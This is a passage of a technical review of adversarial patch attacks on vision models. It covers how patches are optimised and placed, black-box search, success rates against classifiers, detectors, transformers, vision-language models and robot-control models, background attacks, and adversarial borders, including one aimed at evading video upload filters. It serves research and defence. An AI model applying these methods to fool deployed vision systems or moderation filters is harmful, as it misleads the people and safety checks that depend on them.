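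The logarithm makes the attack favour patches that work reliably across positions. A patch that gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one position and 0.01 in another has an average log probability of −2.31. A patch that gives 0.5 in both has the same mean probability but scores higher, with an average log probability of −0.69.

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one patch on all five together, others on a single network, and a black-box patch on four networks for testing on the fifth. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random positions into 400 random test pictures. The target class was "toaster", and the control was an ordinary photograph of a toaster. At the same size, the photograph produced far fewer "toaster" classifications than the optimised patches, so the patches' effect did not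 come only from adding a toaster to the scene.

They also disguised the patch. One way to do this is to limit how much any pixel may differ from a chosen starting image. In the experiment, they instead kept the patch close to a tie-dye pattern in L2 distance and cut it into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness. They also printed an undisguised patch, and a photograph of it on a table next to a banana fooled VGG16.

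The results are plotted as curves, which Karmon and colleagues read as showing that a white-box patch needed to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time, while a disguised patch needed about 35%. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) note that patches trained on four networks did not reliably fool the fifth when they covered less than 10% of the picture.

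A universal patch has to be larger because it cannot rely on its surroundings. If brightening a pixel helps in half of the scenes and hurts in the other half, the effects cancel in the average and the pixel is useless. The patch can use only patterns that push the classifier towards the target class in nearly every scene, and they must be strong enough to work even on images classified by a large margin. Brown and colleagues also required their patch to produce one particular class at any angle and, in the black-box test, on an unseen network. Each of these requirements leaves fewer useful patterns, and a larger area makes up for the loss. LaVAN's universal patches could cover just 2% of the image partly because they were tested on only one known network and always appeared upright at one size.

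### Position and shape

A patch can cause errors in many more pictures if the attacker chooses its position separately for each one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) moved two patches around each picture and counted the pictures in which at least one position caused an error. At 10 by 10 pixels, the two patches succeeded in 69% and 71% of pictures. At 50 by 50, they succeeded in 84% and 94%. Because one success among many positions was enough and any wrong label counted, these figures probably include pictures in which any obstruction at the right spot would have caused an error.

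Trying every position is slow. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) finds a good one faster by moving the mask during the gradient attack, so that the position and the contents improve together.

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) choose the patch's position before changing any pixels. They use Grad-CAM, a method that maps which areas of a picture support the network's answer, and divide this map by an estimate of how easily people would notice a change at each pixel. The estimate is low where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot. The patch goes where the resulting values add up to the highest total over its area. A dog's shaggy flank would score higher than the plain sky behind it, because the flank supports the answer "dog" and its texture hides changes.

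The attack then starts from the original pixels and changes the three colour channels together to keep the base colour. In a test with 28 people who worked with machine learning, participants picked out the altered picture in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% when ordinary PGD had filled a patch under a budget of 16/255. IAP has no such budget, so its patches can contain larger changes, but they can still be harder to see.

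Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, found that effective patch positions have similar distributions on different models. An attacker can therefore learn the distribution on their own model and start the search on the target model at the positions most likely to work.

For universal patches, position matters much less. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) placed them in regions important to the network and found a slight gain that was not statistically significant. Using the same kind of position as in training mattered more. Patches trained at random positions lost little effectiveness wherever they were placed, as expected from an objective that averages over positions.

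The mask can have any outline. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their square with a circle covering 11% of the picture, the attack still reached its target class 99.2% of the time. But irregular outlines may be harder to use. *BadPatch* (2024), which uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches, found that square patches worked better than irregular ones.

Some attacks optimise the patch's outline, which requires describing it with a few adjustable numbers. A method by Chen and colleagues uses a centre point and rays of different lengths, which tends to produce jagged shapes. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) instead draws a smooth curve through a set of movable points, which makes the patch easier to cut out.

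### Finding a patch without gradients

A black-box attacker who sees the model's scores can find a patch by trial and error. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapts its random search for scattered pixels to this task. The patch starts as a jumble of coloured squares. Each step either moves the patch to a random nearby position or repaints a random square inside it. As before, the search keeps only the changes that help the attacker, and it tries smaller changes as it goes on. The last steps adjust one colour channel at a time.

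They tested this on 500 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels and compared it with a white-box attack that optimises both the patch's position and its contents.

| Patch and goal | Network | Random search | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 (0.8% of the area), any wrong label | VGG | 87.8% | 98.3% |
| 20 × 20, any wrong label | ResNet | 79.5% | 82.2% |
| 40 × 40 (3.2% of the area), a random target class | VGG | 72.7% | 99.4% |
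| 40 × 40, a random target class | ResNet | 55.6% | 94.8% |

On ResNet, attacks without gradients did almost as well as attacks with them when any error counted, but much worse when the attacker wanted a particular class. The median untargeted attack took only about 430 queries on either network. The means were between 2,000 and 3,000 because the difficult images used up the full allowance of 10,000.

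The same search can make universal patches. It scores each change on 30 pictures at a time and replaces the pictures and positions every 10,000 queries. After 100,000 queries, patches of 50 by 50 pixels made VGG assign new pictures to the target class 70.8% of the time. Patches that Croce and colleagues made with PGD on a ResNet succeeded only 3.3% of the time when transferred to VGG. An attacker who can query the target model therefore succeeds far more often than one who has only a single substitute model.

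Yang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices to make. For each picture, they train a small network to place patches, and reward it when the target class becomes more probable or, in an untargeted attack, when the true class becomes less probable. Painting every pixel this way would take too many queries, so the attack cuts its patches from a library of textures that Yang and colleagues made in advance using a VGG network, with 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The small network chooses a texture, which part of it to cut out, and where to place it. If one patch is not enough, the attack adds another.

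On ResNet-50, up to eight patches reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%. They covered 3.1% of the picture on average and took 983 queries. Targeted attacks with up to ten patches succeeded 99.7% of the time and covered about 10% of the picture.

Plain grey rectangles covering an average of 6.6% of the image also reduced accuracy to zero. But when Yang and colleagues tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, rectangles of a single optimised colour succeeded only 25.9% of the time, even though they covered 18% of the image. Blank rectangles provide little evidence for a chosen wrong class, although they can hide evidence for the right one.

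PatchAttack's high success rates depend on using several patches, so they do not apply to patch attacks in the strict sense, which change only one connected region. When Croce and colleagues limited PatchAttack to one patch of 20 by 20 pixels, it caused errors in only 46% to 49% of pictures. With one patch of 40 by 40 pixels, it made the classifier output a class chosen by the attacker in 5% to 6% of pictures.

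*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) applies black-box search to detectors, which find the objects in a picture and label each one. Its attack, PatchBandit, also tries to keep the patch small. It lays a grid of possible positions over the picture and describes each by four simple features, including its closeness to an object and the amount of local texture. It uses the results so far to estimate how much each feature helps. It then draws one plausible set of estimates at random and picks the position that looks best under them, a technique called Thompson sampling. The randomness keeps it trying positions whose value is still uncertain.

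To fill the patch, PatchBandit adds several random noise patterns, measures how much each one lowers the detector's confidence, and adjusts the patch towards the patterns that helped most. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. An attack succeeds if the confidence in the original top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower.

PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of pictures with YOLOv5 and 89.7% with Faster R-CNN, both convolutional detectors, and on 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer. The median patch covered 8.3% of the picture for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

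Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The text gives a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5, while the results table lists 1,079. The table also lists a fall in confidence of only 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate near 90%, because every success requires a fall of 0.25. The learned placement may not matter much, since a version without the position features did slightly better on YOLOv5, at 78.9%.

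### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The two founding attacks still work very well if the patch is large and the attacker has the model. Dutta and Zhang tested both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14% of the picture. Across ResNet-50, VGG16 and two Swin transformers, Brown and colleagues' attack succeeded 97.9% to 100% of the time and LaVAN 93.6% to 100%. IAP succeeded 99.4% of the time on the larger Swin model at that size, at least 90.7% with patches of 4% or more, and 72.2% at 2%. Even a patch covering 2% of the picture is still a serious threat to a classifier without defences when the attacker targets one class and hides the patch.

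The success of a patch attack can vary widely between networks of the same type. *Vision Transformers* (2025) carried a patch attack over from convolutional networks to transformers, generating patches for the transformers that were meant to stop them from recognising a person. The patches worked on 40.04% of pictures against a transformer first trained on ImageNet-21k, on 66.40% against its counterpart trained on the smaller, more commonly used ImageNet, and on over 99% against the most vulnerable transformer. The paper links these differences to the data and methods used in initial training.

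*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches from earlier work on ten ImageNet classifiers. The patches succeeded 46.11% of the time on ResNet-18 and 58% on SqueezeNet. Adding random noise to the pictures raised both rates above 75%. Noise causes some errors by itself, so not all of the increase is due to the patch. But photographs from cheap cameras or dark rooms are noisy, so tests on clean pictures may understate the danger of patches in those conditions.

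Defences against patches help, but they leave many errors. Khanal and colleagues put LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet pictures and tested several models designed to resist patches. They measured robust accuracy, which counts a picture only if the correct class wins a vote by a safety margin, so not all the other pictures were successfully attacked. With one patch covering 1% of the picture, their own model scored 53.2% and an older defended transformer, Smoothed-ViT, scored 43.8%. With four such patches, the scores fell to 46.3% and 31.2%.

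Success is harder to define for models that answer in words. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack models that return only text, so the attacker has neither gradients nor scores. Their method, HardPatch, divides the picture into 49 tiles and blacks out each in turn to measure how much the answer changes. It then adds noise to the most sensitive tile, keeps the random variations that move the answer in the desired direction, and goes on to the next tile if necessary, up to four in total.

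In most of the experiments, HardPatch's noise had a budget of 16/255, so it is a masked noise attack rather than a patch attack in the usual sense. Ai and colleagues found that it did better than noise over the whole picture with the same budget. A mask can only remove options when the budget stays the same, so the whole-picture attack must have done worse because its search was poorer. An attacker who sees only text can search four tiles more easily than 49.

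Most of the results are similarity scores between the model's answer and the attacker's chosen text, "Unknown". The average score was 0.814 for Qwen2-VL, 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5, all models from 2023 or 2024. HardPatch counts a targeted attack as successful only above 0.8, so at least some of the attacks on GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 must have failed. Ai and colleagues report a success rate of 81% in one comparison but do not say for which model. The number of queries needed is also unclear. They report 100 to 300 per picture, but the stated settings (100 steps with 200 random variations each) would allow 20,000 for a single tile.

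Universal patches also work on vision-language models. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) made one for infrared images and used GPT-5 to judge the models' answers. With the patch, LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP answered correctly less often. Their answers remained fluent but often named the wrong object or action, so someone who reads only the text could easily miss the failure.

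The largest effect was on models that control robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trained a universal patch on OpenVLA-7B, an open model that turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements, and tested the patch on a different version of the model. In simulation, the robot completed 98.25% of its tasks without the patch and 5.75% with it. With patches made by earlier methods, it completed between 41% and 69%.

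## Why a small region can decide the whole prediction

A LaVAN patch covers 2% of a photograph and leaves the main object in full view, yet the network often assigns more than 90% confidence to the class the attacker chose. A grey rectangle can cause errors by hiding the object. A patch in an empty corner hides very little, so its effect must come from what it adds to the picture and from how the network combines evidence from different parts of it.

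### Saliency and the gradient test

Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to the way image classification is set up. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to pick out the most "salient" one. In their view, a patch determines the prediction because it is much more salient than any real object. They did not measure salience, but they predicted that a detector, which does not have to choose one thing, would label a toaster patch "toaster" and handle the rest of the picture as usual.

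Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch dominates the network's decision by undoing their own attacks on Inception v3. They took small gradient steps over the whole patched picture, either towards the original class or away from the target class, and added up the absolute changes at each pixel. If the patch dominated the decision, most of the changes should fall inside it. In a picture of a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", much of the change fell inside the patch, but much also fell on the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car labelled "iPod", the changes almost completely avoided the patch and strengthened the front of the car.

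Karmon and colleagues repeated this on 2,800 pictures with a patch in the bottom right corner, and looked for the 42 by 42 window where the repair was strongest. A window placed at random would overlap the patch about 2.7% of the time. For patches with ordinary pixel values, the strongest window overlapped the patch in 5.2% to 5.4% of cases when they ranked windows by total change, and in 0.6% to 0.7% when they used the largest single change. For patches with unlimited values, it never overlapped the patch in more than 0.5% of cases. They concluded that the patch is often not particularly salient to the network.

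However, the test measures where small changes would restore the label most efficiently, not what caused the error. The patch caused the error, because nothing else in the picture had changed. In the six-pixel linear model from earlier, the weights are (3, −2, 1, −1, 2, −2), and a patch on the first two pixels lowered the score by 2.5. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so the patch doesn't change it. The four unpatched pixels hold 6 of the total absolute weight of 11, so about 55% of a gradient repair would fall outside the patch, even though the patch caused the whole drop in score. If a patch covered 2% of a larger picture with similar weights everywhere, 98% of the repair would fall outside it.

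Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made a similar measurement on ResNet-50 and on DeiT-small, a vision transformer. Their patch covered 0.51% of the picture. On ResNet-50 it contained 0.42% of the gradient towards the true class, close to its share of the area, as the linear model would predict. On DeiT-small it contained 1.98%, about four times its share, though 98% of the gradient still lay outside the patch. The low salience that Karmon and colleagues found is therefore partly a property of convolutional networks.

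Gradient maps are a poor way to find a patch, but maps of the network's internal activity may do better. In *Concept-Based Masking*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) split the activations of a ResNet-50 into recurring patterns, which they call concepts, and estimated how much each one influences the prediction. For each of the two most influential concepts, they blurred the 5% of pixels where it was most active. This restored the correct prediction for 94% to 96% of the images that a patch had successfully attacked, compared with 52% to 62% when they blurred only the top 1%.

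This result favours the saliency explanation, if "salient" means having a strong effect on influential internal features. But the test covered only ten classes, and Mehrotra and colleagues did not try blurring random areas for comparison. They also did not test a patch designed to evade the defence, and they acknowledge that such a patch might succeed.

### Features of the target class

Karmon and colleagues noticed fur, eyes, beaks and rough overall shapes in many of the LaVAN patches, and describe some as miniature versions of the target class. A recognisable local pattern may help a patch succeed, but it does not reliably predict success. Such a pattern would explain why "baseball", with its distinctive stitching, was an easier target than "volcano". But an iPod is also a compact object with a distinctive pattern, and its patch did badly, with the network giving "iPod" an average score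 below 0.2 for about half of the source classes.

Adding a small photograph of the target class to an image is not enough to make a classifier predict that class. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) shrank real photographs of the target class and pasted them onto other images, covering a sixteenth of each. ResNet-50 gave the target class an average probability of only 0.0024, compared with the 0.001 it would get if all 1,000 classes were equally likely. So if a patch works through features of the target class, it must produce them far more strongly than an ordinary photograph of the same size.

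To find out which features matter, Casper and colleagues made patches with BigGAN, an image generator. They adjusted values inside the generator instead of individual pixels, which gave the patches recognisable shapes. These patches fooled ResNet-50 more effectively than patches whose pixels they had optimised directly with Brown and colleagues' method. Setting pixels directly can produce any patch the generator can, so the pixel method must have searched less well.

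One set of patches, designed to make the network classify bees as flies, contained coloured circles. This gave Casper and colleagues the idea of pasting an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's prediction changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. They tried several objects this way and displayed the six most successful of 50 pictures, so the examples show that these errors exist but not how common they are.

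A person would not consider a traffic light a feature of flies. The patches also looked different when the pictures to be turned into "fly" showed traffic lights instead of bees. The network seems to have learned that coloured circles *together with* a bee suggest a fly. A patch can therefore exploit associations peculiar to the network, some of which depend on what else is in the picture.

Casper and colleagues also trained patches to look like something other than the target. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane (the bird), but its colours and patterns also resembled a pufferfish, perhaps more so once it was shrunk. They point out that such a resemblance is much easier to see when the viewer already knows the target.

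### Can people guess the target?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can see the resemblance. Their sixth experiment used 22 LaVAN pictures that Inception v3 had assigned to the target class with more than 75% confidence. They recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 195. Participants read that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers, then guessed its answer for each picture. They chose between the machine's label and a label drawn at random from the other pictures in the set. Five ordinary photographs of each class appeared beside the labels.

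Among the participants, 87% agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance, and agreement was above chance for all 22 pictures. The result for the pictures is stronger evidence because, if "above chance" means more than half right, a person guessing at random on 22 pictures has about a 42% chance of reaching it. These figures give the share of participants and pictures above chance, not the share of answers that matched the machine's. In the first experiment, which used abstract patterns instead of patched photographs, 98% of people did better than chance, but only 74% of their answers matched the machine's.

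The random alternative made the task easy, because a participant who saw something round and white could choose "baseball" over "milk can" without recognising a baseball. When Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label for the abstract patterns with the network's second choice, the share of pictures with above-chance agreement fell from 94% to 71%. They did not repeat this harder test with the LaVAN patches. They also concede that participants probably would not have recognised most of the adversarial images without the labels to guide them.

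Their explanation is that people distinguish between resembling something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier's output can't show this difference because it must be one label from a list. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the target-feature explanation, in which the patches contain visible hints of their target. It does not explain why those hints affect the label more than a whole subway train in the same photograph.

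### Pooling in convolutional networks

Part of the answer lies in the last steps of the network. ResNet-50 converts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with 2,048 feature values. It averages each feature over the 49 positions and computes the logits from the averages. Because both steps are linear, this is the same as

logit = constant + (1/49) · (sum over the 49 positions of the evidence for the class)

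Averaging does not limit how much one position can contribute. Suppose ten positions each score "dog" 4 points above "toaster" and 38 score the two equally. If the last position scores "toaster" 41 points above "dog", "toaster" wins by 41 to 40. Ordinary objects may never produce such a value, but an attacker can search for a pattern that does. Pooling therefore lets a patch decide the prediction by producing features of the target class at abnormal strength, which connects the saliency explanation with the miniature fur and eyes.

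The patch also affects more than one position in the grid, because each value there depends on a large part of the picture. Pixels near the centre probably influence more of the network than pixels in a corner. In *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, but only 31.1% with one in the centre. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern on pictures whose main object was in a corner, so the effect must come at least partly from the network's structure, and not only from main objects often being central.

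*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers that compare pictures region by region. Each finds the 50 training pictures most similar to the new one, then ranks them again using only the five best-matching pairs of regions. A toaster patch lowered ordinary ResNet-50 accuracy from 76.1% to 55.0%. On the same patched pictures, the new classifiers scored 59.4% and 59.9%, while a simple vote among the most similar training pictures scored 59.3%. Comparing regions therefore added at most 0.6 percentage points to the simple vote, which suggests that unlimited pooling is not the whole problem.

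However, this is a weak test of the pooling explanation because the first step still compares pooled features. If the patch fills the list of 50 with toasters, later comparisons cannot recover the correct class.

### Attention in transformers

In a vision transformer, information can move more directly between parts of the picture. The model represents each tile of the picture, usually 16 by 16 pixels, as a list of numbers called a token. In every attention layer, each token has three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies a token's query with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. The token for a dog's ear can therefore take in information from the nose and the tail.

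The softmax can give one tile nearly all the weight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tiles, so if all scores are 0, each tile gets about 0.5% of the weight. If one tile's key scores 8 and the rest stay at 0, that tile's weight rises to e⁸ / (e⁸ + 195), or about 94%. If that key scores this highly with every query, a tile covering 0.5% of the picture provides most of what every other tile receives.

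Lovisotto and colleagues explain how a single key can match all the queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another. All the queries are therefore in roughly the same direction from a key, so moving the key that way raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others. Training also makes the layers amplify small changes in a token. By one measure, the maximum amplification in the first layer of ViT-B rose from 0.8 before training to 61 afterwards.

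Ordinary attacks make poor use of a transformer's attention weights. When one weight is already near 1, the softmax is almost flat, so its gradient is tiny. In the transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the part of the gradient that passes through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the part that passes through the values. An attack that follows the total gradient therefore mostly changes the information in the patch's token and does little to change how much weight the other tokens give it. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds the attention scores from before the softmax to the objective, so the softmax doesn't shrink their gradient.

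Gu and colleagues provide several kinds of evidence that attention makes DeiT vulnerable to adversarial patches. DeiT's attention maps shifted towards adversarial patches, but away from tiles damaged by ordinary noise or blur. When 160 of the 196 tiles had ordinary damage, DeiT-small made errors on 22.1% of pictures, compared with 43.4% for ResNet-50. The same attention mechanism that helps the model ignore useless tiles also lets an adversarial patch decide the prediction.

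MLP-Mixer, which cuts pictures into tiles but has no attention, was about as robust to patches as ResNet-50. The Swin transformer, in which tiles exchange information only within local windows, was too. Dividing the attention scores by a constant before the softmax also made DeiT more robust. In the example above, dividing by 2 would lower the tile's score from 8 to 4 and its weight from 94% to 22%.

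Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. They placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture near its top left corner and optimised it to make the detector miss objects. In the most vulnerable version of DETR, mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, fell from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the researchers excluded detections that lay mostly under the patch. An attack that only raised the attention scores in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output, worked equally well.

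Brown and colleagues predicted that a patch would not affect a detector's output for other objects, but they had in mind a patch meant to be labelled "toaster", which is not quite the case here. But DETR can report many objects at once, so a small region can dominate even a model that doesn't have to choose a single label.

### Are transformers more vulnerable?

Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but they used faint noise over the whole image. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for such noise, then confined the attack to one tile without limiting how much its pixels could change. The attack chooses a tile that already strongly influences the others and optimises its pixels to cause an error and attract the model's attention. On ResNets, which have no attention mechanism, it chooses the tile by its gradient.

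The table compares the main results for one fully altered tile. The first row comes from a version of Patch-Fool that uses attention only to choose the tile.

| Experiment | Position of the tile | ResNet-50 accuracy | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | the most influential | 24.0% | 6.3% (DeiT-S) |
| Gu and colleagues | averaged over positions | 69.4% | 38.5% (DeiT-small) |
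| Lovisotto and colleagues | top left corner | 49.0% | 13.1% (DeiT-B) |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | centre | 31.1% | 11.7% (DeiT-B) |

The transformer does worse in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the method. Gu and colleagues counted only pictures that both networks had classified correctly beforehand, which raises both of their figures. Placing the patch in a corner makes the convolutional network look better. The search method also matters. With the patch in the corner, DeiT-B kept 36.0% accuracy under an ordinary gradient attack. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, cut this to 16.8%, and using the attention scores lowered it further to 13.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from momentum, a general improvement to the search. Fu and colleagues' largest pair of networks was practically tied, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152.

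The ranking can also reverse when the attack makes smaller changes or alters fewer pixels. With a budget of 8/255 on a single tile, Fu and colleagues found that DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. The transformer was also more robust when the attack changed only a few pixels in a tile, and less robust when it changed many. A faint change to one token may be too weak to redirect the other tokens' attention.

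Gu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny easier to fool with faint patches than ResNet-18, while Fu and colleagues found the opposite. With the same budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of pictures and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Fu and colleagues used the published versions of each network, while Gu and colleagues retrained the ResNets with DeiT's own recipe. Training choices can have a large effect. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, patches fooled a ResNet-18 51.3% of the time when Gu and colleagues trained it with a technique for rescaling its weights, and 71.1% when they added another for rescaling its activations.

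Transformers are also sensitive to how a patch lines up with their tiles. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by one pixel, so that it straddled several tiles, it almost stopped working. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes earlier attacks on transformers as needing exact alignment, which no one can guarantee when sticking a patch on a real object. But a patch optimised for an unaligned position still fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an aligned one. Misalignment therefore weakens a patch much more if the patch is moved after it has been optimised than if it is optimised for the unaligned position.

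The conclusion also depends on which transformers the researchers test. The corner attack by Lovisotto and colleagues reduced accuracy to 13.1% for DeiT-B and to 0.1% for ViT-B, which has the same structure but different training. Gu and colleagues found Swin transformers as robust as convolutional networks.

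## Attacks that leave the object untouched

A patch in an empty corner changes the label while the object stays in full view. An attacker can also alter the entire background and leave the object's own pixels alone. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that people look mainly at the object, so noise that would spoil it is less suspicious in the background and leaves the meaning of the scene intact. Researchers also use such attacks to compare how strongly the object and its surroundings affect the label.

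### Dividing the picture and matching the areas

An attack on the background uses a mask that is 1 outside the object and 0 on it, and an attack on the object uses the reverse. The simplest way to mark the object is to draw a rectangle around it, called a bounding box, but the corners usually contain some background. A segmentation mask follows the object's outline instead. GrabCut, which separates regions by colour and edges, can produce one with a little help from a user. If the outline misses a dog's ear, the "background" attack can change part of the dog, so researchers often check the masks by hand.

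The two regions also need to be the same size for a fair comparison. Suppose the background covers three quarters of the picture and the model's weights are similar everywhere. By the scaling law, an attacker confined to the background then has three times the power of one confined to the object under an L∞ budget, and 1.7 times the power under an L2 budget. A higher success rate in the background could therefore be due entirely to its larger area.

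*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) let attacks on CIFAR-10 change any pixel, then divided the total change on the object by the total change in the background. The ratio was 1.69 when the attack kept the L2 change small and 1.42 when it used LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their features inside a network. A larger share of the change therefore fell in the background with LPIPS. But without knowing the areas of the object and the background, we can't tell from either ratio whether changing a single pixel helps the attacker more on the object or in the background.

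### Equal areas in different places

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, compared regions of nearly equal size. Their method multiplies each step of an ordinary attack by a mask:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gradient) ⊙ m

The gradient comes from the cross-entropy loss described at the start, computed for a chosen wrong class. Each of the 250 steps moves every pixel inside the mask by about 1/255. The only limit on the size of the change is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The regions were a square in the centre, a frame along the edge, and randomly scattered pixels, each covering about 17%, 28% or 45% of the picture. The centre square is only a rough stand-in for the object, since the pictures were not segmented.

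They made the attacks on one of three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and tested them on the other two. For each pair of networks, they started with 2,000 pictures on which the unmasked attack had already transferred. The abstract says that an average of 76% still transferred with a mask, but the rates in the results average about 69%: 61% for the smallest regions, 68% for the middle size and 78% for the largest. These rates measure how much transfer remains under the restriction, and would probably be lower on pictures that had not been selected this way.

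The table gives the average size of the successful changes for two of the pairs, using the smallest regions.

| Region | ResNet-50 to VGG-16: L2 | L∞ | AlexNet to ResNet-50: L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 3.76 | 0.02 | 6.39 | 0.05 |
| Centre square | 2.79 | 0.06 | 5.33 | 0.11 |
| Random pixels | 3.81 | 0.08 | 7.41 | 0.13 |
| Outer frame | 4.32 | 0.11 | 10.1 | 0.20 |

At this size, attacks on the centre needed the smallest L2 change and attacks on the frame needed the largest for all six pairs. Attacks on random pixels needed a smaller change than those on the frame, presumably because some of the pixels fell on the object.

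The paper's title is only partly right about norms. The average L∞ change rose for every region and every pair. The L2 change fell for the small centre square because the attack uses only the gradient's sign at each step. Without a mask, it changes useless pixels as much as useful ones, which wastes much of its L2 change. An attack designed to minimise L2 would not gain from the mask. The averages also leave out the pictures on which the masked attack failed, which were probably the harder ones.

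Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, used real segmentations and changed the same number of pixels in each region. They ran the one-pixel attack on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. On a VGG-16 network, it succeeded 43.4% of the time when it searched the whole picture, 41.6% when it searched only the object, and 18.2% when it searched only the background. Two other networks showed the same pattern. The regions still differed in how many pixel positions the attack could choose from. The search was also imperfect, because changing five background pixels succeeded less often than changing three (48.2% against 51.4%), and a good search would do at least as well with more pixels.

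Pixel for pixel, the object is usually the better target, but changing the whole background can still be enough to fool a classifier. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a PGD attack on nine pictures that made no changes inside the object's bounding box. The attack changed about 49% of the pixels and reduced Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class from 0.71 to 0.0002. The correct class dropped out of the top ten for all nine pictures, one of which the network had already misclassified before the attack. On CIFAR-10, a background attack lowered another network's accuracy from 95.17% to 59.26%.

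Other researchers have applied the idea to different kinds of model. *Attack Anything* (2024) replaces an object's background with an optimised pattern so that detectors miss the object. *When Background Matters* (2026) attacks medical models that take images and text as input. It confines faint noise to areas with no diagnostic content and adds a term to the objective to draw the model's attention there, so that the model gives a wrong but plausible diagnosis.

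### A border around the whole picture

Adversarial framing adds a thin border outside the picture and leaves every original pixel unchanged, including the background. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) had in mind someone who wants to upload forbidden videos and get them past a site's filter without spoiling them for viewers.

The border is universal, so training puts the same one around every picture in each batch. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to lower the average log probability of the correct classes. A sigmoid function keeps the border's values between 0 and 1. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which was 76.13% without a border.

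| Border | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.99% | 72.90% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| Random noise | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| Optimised | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The black and random borders do little damage, so nearly all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. A border one pixel wide makes up less than 2% of the enlarged picture, about the same share as a LaVAN patch, but it does more damage than LaVAN's universal patches did to Inception v3. Its shape may be one reason. In ResNet-50's final grid, 24 of the 49 positions lie along the edge, and a border can affect all of them directly, while a corner patch sits over only a few.

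Most of the misclassified images were labelled "maypole", which Żołna and colleagues attribute to the bright colours of maypoles. The method also works for other classes. Four-pixel borders trained for eight randomly chosen target classes succeeded 99.66% of the time on average. Scaling the framed picture back to its original size blurs the border into neighbouring pixels and weakens the attack. Accuracy was then 56.12% with the thinnest border, but only 1.19% with the widest. On a video classifier, a four-pixel border lowered accuracy from 85.95% to 2.05%.

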